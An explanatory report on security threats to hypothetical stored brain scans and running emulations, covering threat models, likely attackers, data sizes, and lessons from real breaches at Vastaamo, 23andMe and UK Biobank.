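# Computer security threats to stored brain scans and running emulations

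## What are a brain scan and an emulation, and how close are they?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, then run a software model, called an emulation, meant to reproduce what that brain does. Science fiction has used the idea for decades, usually calling it "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a technical roadmap written at Oxford University that researchers in the field still refer to.

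Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, the scan and the running program would both be computer data, and attackers could copy, alter or delete them, or lock the owner out, as they do with hospital records and company files. Unlike with a hospital record, they could also use the stored data to start an emulation without the consent of the person it records, which is called unauthorized instantiation. Because there is no human emulation to study, the evidence about these threats comes from breaches of comparable data and laboratory attacks on comparable machines, and much of the rest is argument.

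### From tissue to running program

Current scanning methods destroy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that technicians first chemically fix the dead tissue to hold its structure in place, then cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). At this stage the record of the person is still a physical object, so a thief would have to take the sections themselves.

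An electron microscope then photographs each section, and the full set of images is the raw scan. Participants in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap expected a human emulation to need a resolution of 5 nanometres within each section, with a section every 50 nanometres. The images of a whole human brain would take up billions of terabytes. They would show which neurons connect to which, but very little about the receptors and ion channels that set how strongly a connection acts, so even a complete set could lack much of the information a model needs. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the connections, and it preserves chemical labels on the proteins.

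Software then lines up the images, traces the outline of every neuron through the stack and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct the software's mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome, which records the neurons, their shapes and their connections.

To make a wiring map run, modellers have to add data about each neuron and synapse, such as the type of cell and the strength of the connection. Sandberg and Bostrom call the finished collection an "inventory database". The mind file is this kind of record. It is much smaller than the raw scan and holds what is needed to start an emulation. The emulator software contains the general rules for how a neuron's state changes over time, and presumably the same software could run many different people, with only the mind file differing from person to person.

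Once the emulation is running, its current state can be stored too. A snapshot is a saved copy of that state from which an operator could restart the emulation. If the emulation can learn, a snapshot also contains whatever it has learned since the scan, including anything people have told it in confidence.

### The parts of a running system

A brain model on its own has no sensations and cannot act, so Sandberg and Bostrom describe three programs that exchange signals. The brain emulator calculates the brain's activity. The body simulator turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends back sensations and some information about the body's internal state, such as its blood sugar. The environment simulator models the surroundings and is the most convenient place to connect the emulation to the outside world. A robot could replace the simulated body. The body simulator would then only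 need to translate between nerve signals and the robot's machinery, and the computer running the brain emulator could be somewhere else.

An emulated person probably could not go long without the last two. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

Each program is a separate target. Altering the brain model alters the person. An attacker who controls the simulated body or environment could leave the brain model untouched and feed it false pain or false news. Sandberg and Bostrom place a supervising layer above the three programs to allocate computing power and handle backups, firewalls and encryption. The emulation runs on a host, which consists of the hardware, the system software and their operator. An intruder in the supervising layer or the host might not need to attack the other parts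 separately.

Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting, from whom, and against which kinds of attack. They sort the possible harms under three headings:

- **Confidentiality** means keeping data secret. A laboratory employee who copies a mind file onto a private drive breaches it, even though the original stays exactly where it was.
- **Integrity** means keeping data unaltered. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that synapses missed during reconstruction could erase or distort memories. They have accidents in mind, but somebody who deleted the same synapses on purpose would do the same damage.
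- **Availability** means keeping data usable when someone needs it. A fire that destroys the only snapshot of an emulation ends its availability, though nobody has read or changed anything.

An emulation is vulnerable in all three ways. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's observation that the data that make up an emulation "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system", and that someone could illicitly copy it without detection.

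Encryption is the standard protection for stored data. It scrambles a file mathematically, so a thief who pulls the storage chip out of an encrypted phone gets what looks like random noise. The key is the secret number that reverses the scrambling. In one widely used standard, the key is only 32 bytes long, short enough to fit on a slip of paper, and the safety of an enormous scan can depend on keeping it secret. If a clinic lost the only key to an encrypted mind file, it could not in practice recover the file.

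### Where the technology stands in late 2026

The fruit fly appears to have the largest brain that anyone has mapped whole, modelled and connected to a simulated body. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed such a fly, and Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives the details. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. It comes from a map of one adult female's brain by the FlyWire project, whose participants proofread 139,255 neurons. (At the launch, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gave the lower figure of "over 125,000", which is closer to the 127,400 that Zanichelli and colleagues report for the published model on which Eon built.)

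In Eon's video the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom itself when virtual dust builds up on its body, then carries on and eats. Every 15 milliseconds the system sends signals about events in the virtual world to the matching sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response, reads the activity of a few output neurons and moves the body accordingly.

The brain model controls less of the behavior in the video than it appears to. The walking comes from controllers that engineers trained separately to imitate real flies. A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses only a few of them, and its team chose by hand how to link them to the body's movements. Signals from the fly's eyes reach the brain model but hardly affect what it does.

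This fly also cannot form memories. Brains are thought to store lasting memories by changing their synapses, and Eon Systems acknowledges that plasticity (the capacity for such change) and learning are "largely missing" from the model. Its connections keep essentially the same strengths they had at the start. A snapshot taken after an hour of running would therefore add little to the original file except the fly's activity at that instant.

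In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a larger map in *A connectomics milestone*. It shows the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the most neurons in any brain map so far. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, which should help researchers work out how the brain controls the body. Anyone can download the map, and within two weeks hobbyists were posting videos of "fly brains" playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code behind these demonstrations and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concluded, "We have not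 uploaded flies". Still, the episode is an early indication of how quickly strangers will try to run a brain map once they have one.

Mice are much further off. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 450 cubic millimetres. The largest piece that researchers have densely reconstructed, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, fewer than a fly has. Software detected 523 million synapses in the piece, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres through which neurons send signals. One current project aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres in five years with two advanced electron microscopes. Imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes.

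The equivalent human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. A surgeon removed it during an operation for epilepsy. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, and the original release included 104 that experts had proofread, which took more than three and a half hours per cell.

Simulations as large as a human brain exist. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion model neurons, about as many as a person has. Lu and colleagues estimated the connections from medical imaging of whole brain regions, so the model does not reproduce any particular person's wiring. It also ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. An emulation's speed would determine its subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it. At a hundredfold slowdown, one day for the emulation would take more than three months in the outside world.

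More microscopes would close only part of the gap, because modellers also need to know how each neuron behaves. In small transparent animals, such as young zebrafish, researchers can record the activity of most of the brain and use the recordings to tune a model. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to do that in a human brain, so modellers would have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure alone, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Januszewski and Jain state that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

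### Could it work at all?

Experts disagree about whether better technology would ever be enough for emulation. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, presents emulation as a way to copy intelligence without necessarily understanding it, provided that the copy is faithful enough. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), he estimated a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, if it is feasible at all. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that it is. A wiring map leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin that can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, they act on every cell and synapse. Mandelbaum adds that consciousness may depend on the biological material itself. A copy without feelings might then lack desires, and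 on some theories a mind without desires has no beliefs either. The first objection is strong against anyone who expects wiring alone to suffice, but most participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap already expected to need finer detail, so it mainly makes the project longer and more expensive. There is also some evidence that wiring explains a fair amount of brain function. The published fly model under Eon's demonstration, which adds predicted chemical types and a single fitted number to the map, got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Those tests covered feeding and grooming, though, and provide little evidence about memory or character. On consciousness, Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still plausible, and Sandberg concedes that nobody can settle feasibility in advance.

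Theft would matter even if Mandelbaum is right about consciousness. Zanichelli and colleagues compare an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the language model will probably make something up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory itself or report that it had none. Anyone able to question an emulation could therefore learn things the person never wrote down, such as a password, a patient's diagnosis or the name of an informant. Scanning currently requires a dead brain, so much of the harm would fall on other people who are still alive, whether or not the emulation felt anything. The objection about missing chemistry is more relevant here, because a model that lacked the right chemistry might remember badly, and a thief could get nothing, or false secrets about real people.

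## Who would attack a stored or running mind, and what would they gain?

A threat model for emulation starts with the assets worth protecting. These include the raw scan, the mind file, the snapshots, the encryption keys, the running state (everything the computer holds in memory while the emulation is thinking) and the sensory channels (which carry signals between the brain emulator and the simulated body and surroundings). The table gives one hypothetical attack on each asset under each heading.

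| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scan | A storage contractor copies the images and builds a mind file from them | An intruder edits the images before software traces the neurons, adding false connections | A saboteur wipes the images after scanning has destroyed the brain, so nobody can ever build a better model |
| Mind file | A thief copies the file and starts an emulation elsewhere | A vandal weakens the synapses that store one memory | Ransomware encrypts the only copy |
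| Snapshot | A rival firm steals the snapshot that an emulated lawyer's operator saved after a client meeting | An operator swaps the latest snapshot for an older one, and the emulation restarts without its last month | An intruder deletes every snapshot, then crashes the emulation |
| Running state | A spy reads the host's memory while the emulation recalls a password | A technician alters the simulated brain chemistry to make the emulation docile | An operator halts the program |
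| Sensory channels | An eavesdropper records everything the emulation sees and hears | An impostor feeds in a forged call from a relative | An attacker blocks all input, leaving the emulation in darkness and silence |
| Keys | An employee copies the key to a stolen mind file | An attacker substitutes a different key, so that only the attacker can open the next backup | An administrator destroys the only key |

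### Why an emulation would be exposed

Many of these attacks need little more than the right login, which is why Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers emulations unusually vulnerable to erasure, alteration and secret copying. He adds that emulations have no self-contained bodies and depend for their survival on "hardware they might not have causal control over". Chomanski quotes this passage and compares the dependence to a small child's.

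Ordinary bodies give people a good deal of protection, because an assailant has to come close and usually leaves an injury or a witness. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that someone could torture an emulation and leave no direct physical evidence.

Ordinary computers already treat every program this way, so Sandberg's argument doesn't depend on any forecast about neuroscience. The claim about undetected copying is less certain than the rest, because a well-run system logs who reads which file, and an operator might notice a very large transfer. But an intruder with full control of the system could often edit the logs.

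### What emulations would fear from theft

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", are cheap to make, and uses standard economics and social science to forecast what their society would be like. His forecasts depend on that assumption. He expects most ems to fear "mind theft", the theft of a copy of their mental state, because it could lead to torture, slavery, the exposure of their secrets, and the loss of what they or others had invested in them.

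In Hanson's scenario, emulations fear death much less. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of Em, by Robin Hanson* (2016) quotes a passage from the book that contrasts the two fears, saying that emulations worry little about the end of the particular copy they happen to be. This is presumably because backups are cheap. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time, so one that crashed would lose very little.

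An attacker could steal a mind by stealing any of its backups. *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of connecting brains to computers, notes that a person stored as data would need backups against viruses and drive failures, and asks who would have access to them. Keeping copies in more places makes the data easier to recover but harder to keep confidential. Encrypting the copies helps, but the owner then has to protect the keys.

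Of Hanson's four reasons, slavery has the most disputed economics, and he himself expects competition to remove most of the profit. If employers can pay to copy willing workers, wages should fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting the computer and its utilities. A slave owner would still have to pay that cost, and would save only the difference between it and the wage. That saving would be three quarters of the wage at the top of Hanson's range, which seems like a strong incentive, but almost nothing at the bottom. The profit would be larger in the early years, because Hanson expects wages to fall this far only once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs.

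In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) thinks the incentives to pirate emulations would be greater than for any software today, because labour makes up a much larger share of business costs than software does. He imagines a developer who spends heavily on improving an emulation and needs to recover the money by limiting how many copies work. A pirate would get the improved worker without paying for the improvement. The two views are compatible, since cheap volunteers could undercut slaves in ordinary jobs while a highly trained emulation that its developer refused to copy freely would still be well worth stealing.

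Hanson also expects a few emulations to let anyone copy and run them, much as some programmers give away their code. He foresees some of them serving as "open-source" lovers, available to any emulation that wanted one. Copying an emulation that had agreed to it would not be an attack, so a threat model has to record what each person has agreed to. Withdrawing that consent later would be very hard, since strangers would already have the file.

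### The attackers

Thieves after money are the easiest attackers to study, because they already steal comparable data. In 2018 Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the Finnish psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and downloaded a database covering some 33,000 clients. He later extorted both the company and its patients and was sentenced to nearly seven years in prison, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Quartz's *Finnish hacker imprisoned for accessing thousands of psychotherapy records and demanding ransoms* reports that a court found him guilty of nearly 21,000 blackmail attempts. An extortionist with a stolen mind file could similarly target the company storing it, the person's family, and anyone whose secrets the person knew.

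Such thieves don't necessarily need much skill. In 2023 an intruder got into customer accounts at the DNA-testing company 23andMe by trying passwords stolen in earlier, unrelated breaches. The UK's data protection regulator, which describes the attack in *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (ICO, 2025), found that the company asked for no extra verification before a user downloaded raw genetic data.

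A rival firm would want skills more than secrets. Hanson's 1994 article compares training emulations to developing software, since the first copy is expensive and the rest are cheap. A competitor that bribed an employee for one snapshot could skip years of training. Using the stolen worker openly would be risky, though, because customers or former colleagues might recognise it.

An intelligence service might steal a copy of a foreign official's mind to learn what the official remembers, and a government might steal minds for their labour. Shulman suggests that an economy run on emulations could double in size within weeks, in which case a country with more productive emulations might soon dominate the others economically and militarily. That would give states a strong motive for theft if the growth estimate is anywhere near right, but the estimate is speculative.

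A state may also be able to get the data without breaking in. In *Your Mind*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rad and Arlen (2009) considered eight places where somebody might keep data in the United States, from an online document to a phone in a pocket, and judged none of them safe. On commercial encryption, they said, "You'll give up the key." The talk was deliberately provocative and concerned ordinary files and memory aids, not emulations. Still, a company holding the keys to a dead client's mind file would probably have less reason to resist a court order than the client would have had.

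Insiders already have the access that other attackers must obtain. A technician might use their own work account to copy a mind file for a bribe, or to alter one out of resentment. Encryption offers little protection against an employee whose job includes handling the keys.

The host is a harder case because its operator could be the attacker. A dishonest operator might run extra copies and keep their earnings, or secretly slow an emulation down to save money on computing. Brain implants already raise a milder version of this problem. *The Handbook of Information Security for Advanced Neuroprosthetics* (Gladden, 2017) considers devices that one person operates and another carries. The problem is milder there because the carrier has a body outside the device and can complain to someone.

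Some of what a host did might even be legal. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson on Econlib (2016), predicted that "A large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves". He argues that most people would not regard emulations as human and would write their laws accordingly, and that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. Hanson, by contrast, expects mind theft to inspire great moral outrage in a society made up largely of emulations. Caplan's argument seems stronger for the early period, when emulations would be few and have little political power. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, an account of a talk by Sandberg, also raises the possibility that emulations would lack legal rights and that people would dispute who owns a brain scan. If the law treated the file as the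 operator's property, running it against the recorded person's wishes might not be an offence.

The main illustration of attacks by personal enemies comes from fiction. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* describes Richard Morgan's novels, in which a killer restored from an old bootleg copy of the hero hunts him, and a sadist with such a copy could torture it indefinitely. The novels are not evidence that anybody would do this, but they illustrate a motive that Hanson's economics leaves out. Falling wages would not discourage an attacker who wanted revenge rather than the victim's work.

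Any of these attackers with a usable mind file and the equipment to run it could ignore any rules its owner had set. RAND, a research organisation, similarly says that a thief who stole an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

### How a mind differs from DNA and medical records

People can replace a leaked password, but they couldn't replace the contents of their mind. DNA and therapy notes have the same problem, and one 23andMe customer told the ICO after a breach that "you can't change your genetic makeup." In one respect a mind would be less harmful to lose than a genome, because a DNA record stays accurate while a record of a mind becomes partly outdated. A ten-year-old snapshot would contain old passwords and outdated professional knowledge, but the childhood memories and most of the confidences in it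 would not go out of date.

The harm also spreads to other people in all three cases. The 23andMe accounts included family trees, and another customer worried about what the breach could mean for relatives. A genome reveals things about a person's relatives, and a mind file could reveal things about anyone the person had known well, including people who never agreed to the scan.

Copying a digital file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months. The attack on 23andMe, for example, began in April 2023. The company investigated isolated unauthorised activity in July, and in August it dismissed as a hoax a claim that somebody had stolen data on more than 10 million users. It confirmed the breach only in October, after an employee found the data advertised on Reddit.

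23andMe found out about its breach because the thief advertised the data for sale, and Kivimäki had to contact his victims to blackmail them. Somebody who stole a mind file to put it to work, or to hurt it, would not need to tell anyone, so the theft could plausibly stay secret for much longer than those at 23andMe and Vastaamo did. Hanson warned in 1994 that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves "in various hidden corners", though the number is a guess.

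The largest difference from past data breaches is that the stolen data might itself be a victim. The ICO lists financial exploitation, surveillance and discrimination as possible results of the 23andMe breach, all of which affect living people rather than the data. The Finnish court likewise called Kivimäki's crimes "very damaging" because of the psychological state of the patients. If emulations can have experiences, each copy run without authorization would be another person who could be harmed. *Cyborg Mind* suggests that hacking a stored person might belong in the same category as rape, and asks whether the backups could be persons too.

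A mind file that nobody is running has no brain activity, so it is hard to see how it could suffer. The case for calling it a victim is much stronger once somebody runs it. Nobody knows whether a running emulation would feel anything, but in the talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg advised assuming that it could have the same mental processes as the original brain.

Following that advice would change what investigators do after a theft. Police who find stolen medical files on a criminal's computer can secure the evidence and have the remaining copies deleted, as the patients would want, but deleting a stolen emulation running there might kill someone who remembered being the victim and had been waiting for help.

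## How could brain-scan data be stolen or leak?

A thief would have to copy a mind before running it. How hard the copying would be depends first on which file they target, because a raw scan would be roughly 300,000 times larger than a mind file.

### Which file a thief would want

The best guide to the size of a raw scan is a 1.05-cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex that a surgeon removed during an epilepsy operation. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) describe cutting it into 5,019 sections, each about 34 nanometres thick, and photographing them at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The images took up about 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). A whole brain is about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so a scan of it at that resolution would take up about 1.9 million petabytes.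 *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites a separate estimate of about 2 million petabytes.

In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) calculates how many bytes a mind file needs to list every synapse. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 5 bytes, and identifying one of its contact points takes 2. A synapse joins two neurons, so a basic record takes 14 bytes. Listing the sending neuron once for all its outputs cuts this to 9, while adding the position and size of both contact points raises it to 46. Assuming 10,000 synapses per neuron, Nowinski calculates a total of 430 trillion synapses, so the basic list takes about 6 petabytes.

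These inputs are uncertain. Published counts of synapses per neuron range from 1,000 to 30,000, and the list of connections takes between 0.14 and 95 petabytes across all of Nowinski's cases. Nowinski also halves the total to avoid counting each synapse twice. If the published counts already include only one end of each synapse, that halving is a mistake and the sizes would double. A mind file would also need the strength and chemistry of each synapse, which the list leaves out. Storing four more bytes per synapse would add 1.7 petabytes, and storing 100 more bytes instead would add 43 petabytes.

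A fast data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes, per second. At that speed a petabyte takes about 22 hours.

| File | Size | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the published cubic millimetre | 1.4 petabytes | 31 hours |
| Raw scan of a whole brain | 1.9 zettabytes | 4,800 years |
| Synapse list, 1,000 per neuron, 9 bytes each | 0.39 petabytes | 9 hours |
| Synapse list, 10,000 per neuron, 14 bytes each | 6 petabytes | 5.6 days |
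| Nowinski's largest case | 95 petabytes | 88 days |

A thief would therefore want the mind file, and the uncertainties above are far too small to change that. A thief taking disks would need more than 60 million 30-terabyte drives for the raw scan but only 200 for a 6-petabyte mind file, and those would fit in a van. Sending the same file over an ordinary 1-gigabit office line would take a year and a half, and a cap on outgoing traffic could make it take much longer.

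If software for tracing neurons improved, the owner could build a better mind file from the raw scan, while a thief who had taken only the old file would be left with its errors.

### From the laboratory to the scrapyard

In the scanning laboratory, the tissue remains a target even after imaging. Shapson-Coe and colleagues collected their sections on tape, and if a laboratory kept such a tape, somebody could photograph the sections again. The images are also poorly protected while software aligns and traces them, because in practice it has to decrypt them first. The tracing results are the easiest to carry out of the building. Software found 150 million synapses in that study's cubic millimetre of tissue, and at 14 bytes each they would take up 2.1 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

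Attackers could also intercept scan data as it is sent between institutions. Researchers at Harvard and Google worked together on the cortex sample, and a clinic that scanned whole brains would probably also send its images to outside specialists. Encryption protects data in transit, but an eavesdropper can record the encrypted traffic, hoping to decrypt it later.

The simplest way for a brain scan to leak from cloud storage is for someone to forget to restrict access to it, which would let a thief copy it without breaking in. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) reports on more than 35,000 apps, built with the AI coding tool Grok Build, that anyone could open without signing in.

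Backups and old drives are easy to overlook. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where the file is, so a drive that a clinic resells may still hold readable data. If a mind file is spread over 200 drives, some will fail every year. A technician can't overwrite a drive that no longer starts, but somebody with specialist equipment might still be able to read it. One drive would contain only about half a percent of the file, and nothing readable if the clinic had encrypted the data first.

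Insiders appear to have leaked health data from UK Biobank, a British charity that supplies data on about 500,000 volunteers to approved scientists. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned the charity that somebody was offering its data on a Chinese online marketplace, and the charity found two more listings (UK Biobank, 2026). According to *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China* (Hallam, 2026), one of the three listings covered 500,000 people. In two of the cases, hospitals in China confirmed that a person with no role in the approved project had used a registered colleague's account.

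UK Biobank had already stopped researchers from downloading the original files from its cloud platform. They could still export their own results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records. The charity believes that the sellers altered the records and exported them this way, and that nobody bought them. It has closed the platform until it can check outgoing files, and expects to have an automated system early in 2027. Such a check should work better for mind files, which could be petabytes in size, because legitimate research results are rarely that large.

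Older copies are a harder problem. Until mid-2024 most researchers could download the data to their own computers if they promised to delete their copies when the project ended, and UK Biobank now has to track those copies down. One of the hospitals reported that it had inspected every storage device the seller had used and found nothing more, but an inspection can't rule out copies on a device that nobody mentioned. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that custodians should keep overseeing data after they grant access and hold institutions accountable for what happens to it. This seems like the minimum for a mind file, since one forgotten copy would be enough to start an emulation.

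The charity also wrote to about 425,000 participants to let them decide whether to stay in the study. About 57,000 others had died since joining. As long as scanning destroys the brain, everyone with a mind file will have died too, and nobody can offer them that choice unless an emulation of them is running.

### When the custodian goes bankrupt

A custodian that runs out of money can also lose control of its data, even without a theft. 23andMe, which had a data breach and later went bankrupt, is the closest real case of permanent personal data changing hands.

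In the 23andMe data breach, an attacker got into just over 18,000 accounts with reused passwords, which affected almost 7 million people, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into data breach at 23andMe* (2025). Customers could choose to share details with their genetic relatives, so each account gave access to the names, locations and ethnic origins of nearly 400 other people on average. Fewer than 22% of customers had turned on stronger login protection, which the company had left optional to keep logging in convenient.

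The investigators also describe a day in July 2023 when the attacker's software logged in to one free account over a million times and the whole site stopped working, but 23andMe still did not realise that it was being breached. This is a reason for caution about the transfer times above, because five days of unusual traffic should be easy to spot, but only if somebody is looking and understands what they see. After 23andMe discovered the breach, it took four days to reset customers' passwords and about a month to switch off downloads of raw DNA data.

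In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with $256 million. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that genetic information is fundamentally different from the buildings and furniture that bankrupt companies usually sell, as OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) reports. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up in May, won a second round of bidding with $305 million. The sale included customers' saliva samples as well as their genetic data, which covered more than 13 million people according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Wins Approval of $305 Million Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025).

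Five states objected that the company was not asking each of their residents to opt in, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. California asked for a delay while it appealed, but Judge Brian Walsh refused. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes his reason: "They remain free to delete their accounts and data at any time."

That reasoning would not apply to mind files. A dead client can't log in and delete anything. A running emulation could ask for deletion, but it would have to ask the company that controls its computer, and if the file were its only backup, deleting it could put the emulation's life at risk. The states' demand for consent in advance suits mind files better. A client could state before the scan who may take over the file and what should happen to it if no acceptable buyer appears.

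The financial penalties came late and were fairly small. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026) reports that a judge approved the payout in July 2026. Smalley's *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (2026) reports another $18 million for 42 other states and $6 million for California, which still needed court approval in October. The total is about $71 million, roughly $10 per person affected and less than a quarter of the sale price. The California settlement preserves customers' right to have their data deleted and their samples destroyed, but it can't retrieve the data the attacker copied in 2023.

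### Does removing the name help?

Custodians often remove names from data to limit the damage if it leaks. This works less well for brain scans than one might expect, even for the coarse scans that hospitals make today.

An MRI scan of the head includes the face, so face-recognition software can sometimes match it to a photograph of the person. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) tested this with scans and photographs of 182 people. They made 81 pictures of the face from each scan, varying the angle and lighting, and used free face-recognition software to compare them with the photographs. The best programs picked the right person 58 to 59% of the time. Earlier tests with a commercial Microsoft service reached up to 98%, but Microsoft has since restricted access to it.

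These figures are for a fairly easy task, because the right scan was always in a small set. Searching the whole world for the owner of one anonymous scan is much harder, as *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* points out. Researchers can also blur or replace the face before they share a scan, but the folds of the brain are distinctive too. *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* concludes that complete anonymity is unlikely for this reason, although an attacker would need another scan of the same person for comparison.

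Patterns of brain activity can also identify people. Functional MRI measures how strongly activity in different regions rises and falls together. In *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) used about 3,300 such scans and found that as few as 40 of 64,620 connections between regions were enough to tell people apart. Even small random samples of connections worked, so deleting a few revealing ones would do little to prevent identification.

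A later paper, *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan*, reports that the method also worked on separate scans of 483 people aged 18 to 89. *The confound of head position in within-session connectome fingerprinting in infants* reports matching 84 to 91% of infants when both halves of the data came from one scanning session, but only 3 of 44 across two sessions. The position of the baby's head may explain some of the success within a session, so a high match rate is only convincing if the scans come from different days.

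None of these studies involved reading anyone's memories, and all of them used scans of living people. A raw scan of an extracted brain would not include a face, but the brain's folds might still match an old hospital MRI from the same person. If the mind file worked, a thief could also start the emulation and ask its name.

### Open maps and closed ones

Brain maps have so far been shared openly. The large fly and mouse maps are public, as is the map of a sample of human cortex from a 45-year-old woman. *The BigBrainWarp toolbox for integration of BigBrain 3D histology with multimodal neuroimaging* describes a map of a 65-year-old man's entire brain, which anyone can download at a resolution of 40 micrometres. Outside scientists have benefited from this openness, for example by using the mouse and human maps to study tiny blood vessels in *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the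 neurovascular unit*.

The two human datasets seem safe enough to publish because one covers less than a millionth of a brain and the other is thousands of times too coarse to show synapses. Publishing a complete human scan at synaptic resolution would be riskier, even if nobody yet knew how to run it, because a public file can't be recalled once better methods arrive.

Such a scan would be hard to keep private because mapping projects rely on outside help. Shapson-Coe and colleagues checked 104 cells in one version of their map and found that each needed, on average, 257 cuts where software had wrongly merged it with a neighbour and 504 joins where software had split it. They judged the whole job too large for one laboratory and let anybody apply to help. A clinic could not safely do that with a client's brain. It would need software accurate enough to make most human checking unnecessary,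 or proofreaders who each saw only a small piece, on computers from which no data could be copied. *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), from Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, already sets expectations for how custodians give approved users access to human DNA data, and similar rules would be a natural starting point for brain scans.

### Copy now, read later

Encryption would protect the data in many of these leaks, but that protection can fail later. A thief can copy an encrypted file today and keep it until somebody finds a way to decrypt it. This hardly matters for a credit card number, because the card will have expired by then, but much of a mind file would still be sensitive.

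The weak point in encryption is usually how a system handles the key. Most systems encrypt a large file with a fast cipher, then encrypt the cipher's key with a public-key method so that they can send the key or store it beside the file. Common public-key methods rely on problems that would take ordinary computers an impossibly long time, such as finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a given number. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly, so a thief who had recorded both the encrypted file and the encrypted key could recover the key and read everything. The fast cipher is much safer. The best known quantum attack on a 32-byte key would reduce the work from about 2^256 guesses to about 2^128, which is still far too many to try.

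Post-quantum encryption replaces the vulnerable public-key step with one based on different mathematical problems, for which nobody knows a fast quantum method. The US standards agency NIST published its first standards for it in 2024, and it runs on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that the new problems are hard, so a mathematical discovery could still break the encryption. Switching to it also doesn't protect data that a thief has already copied, because the owner can re-encrypt only the copies they still have. A clinic would therefore have to use post-quantum encryption from the first day of scanning.

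Long waits would also suit a mind thief because the thief might have to wait anyway. Sandberg expects computers will very likely be able to store an emulation many years before they can run one.

Almond (2006), in *Indirect Mind Uploading*, imagines people who record their lives in great detail so that a future AI can adjust a model brain until it reproduces the recordings. The archives would be embarrassing if they leaked today, but whoever rebuilds the person later must be able to read them. Almond proposes encrypting them with a key just short enough for a future society's computers to guess, so that nobody would have to look after the key in the meantime.

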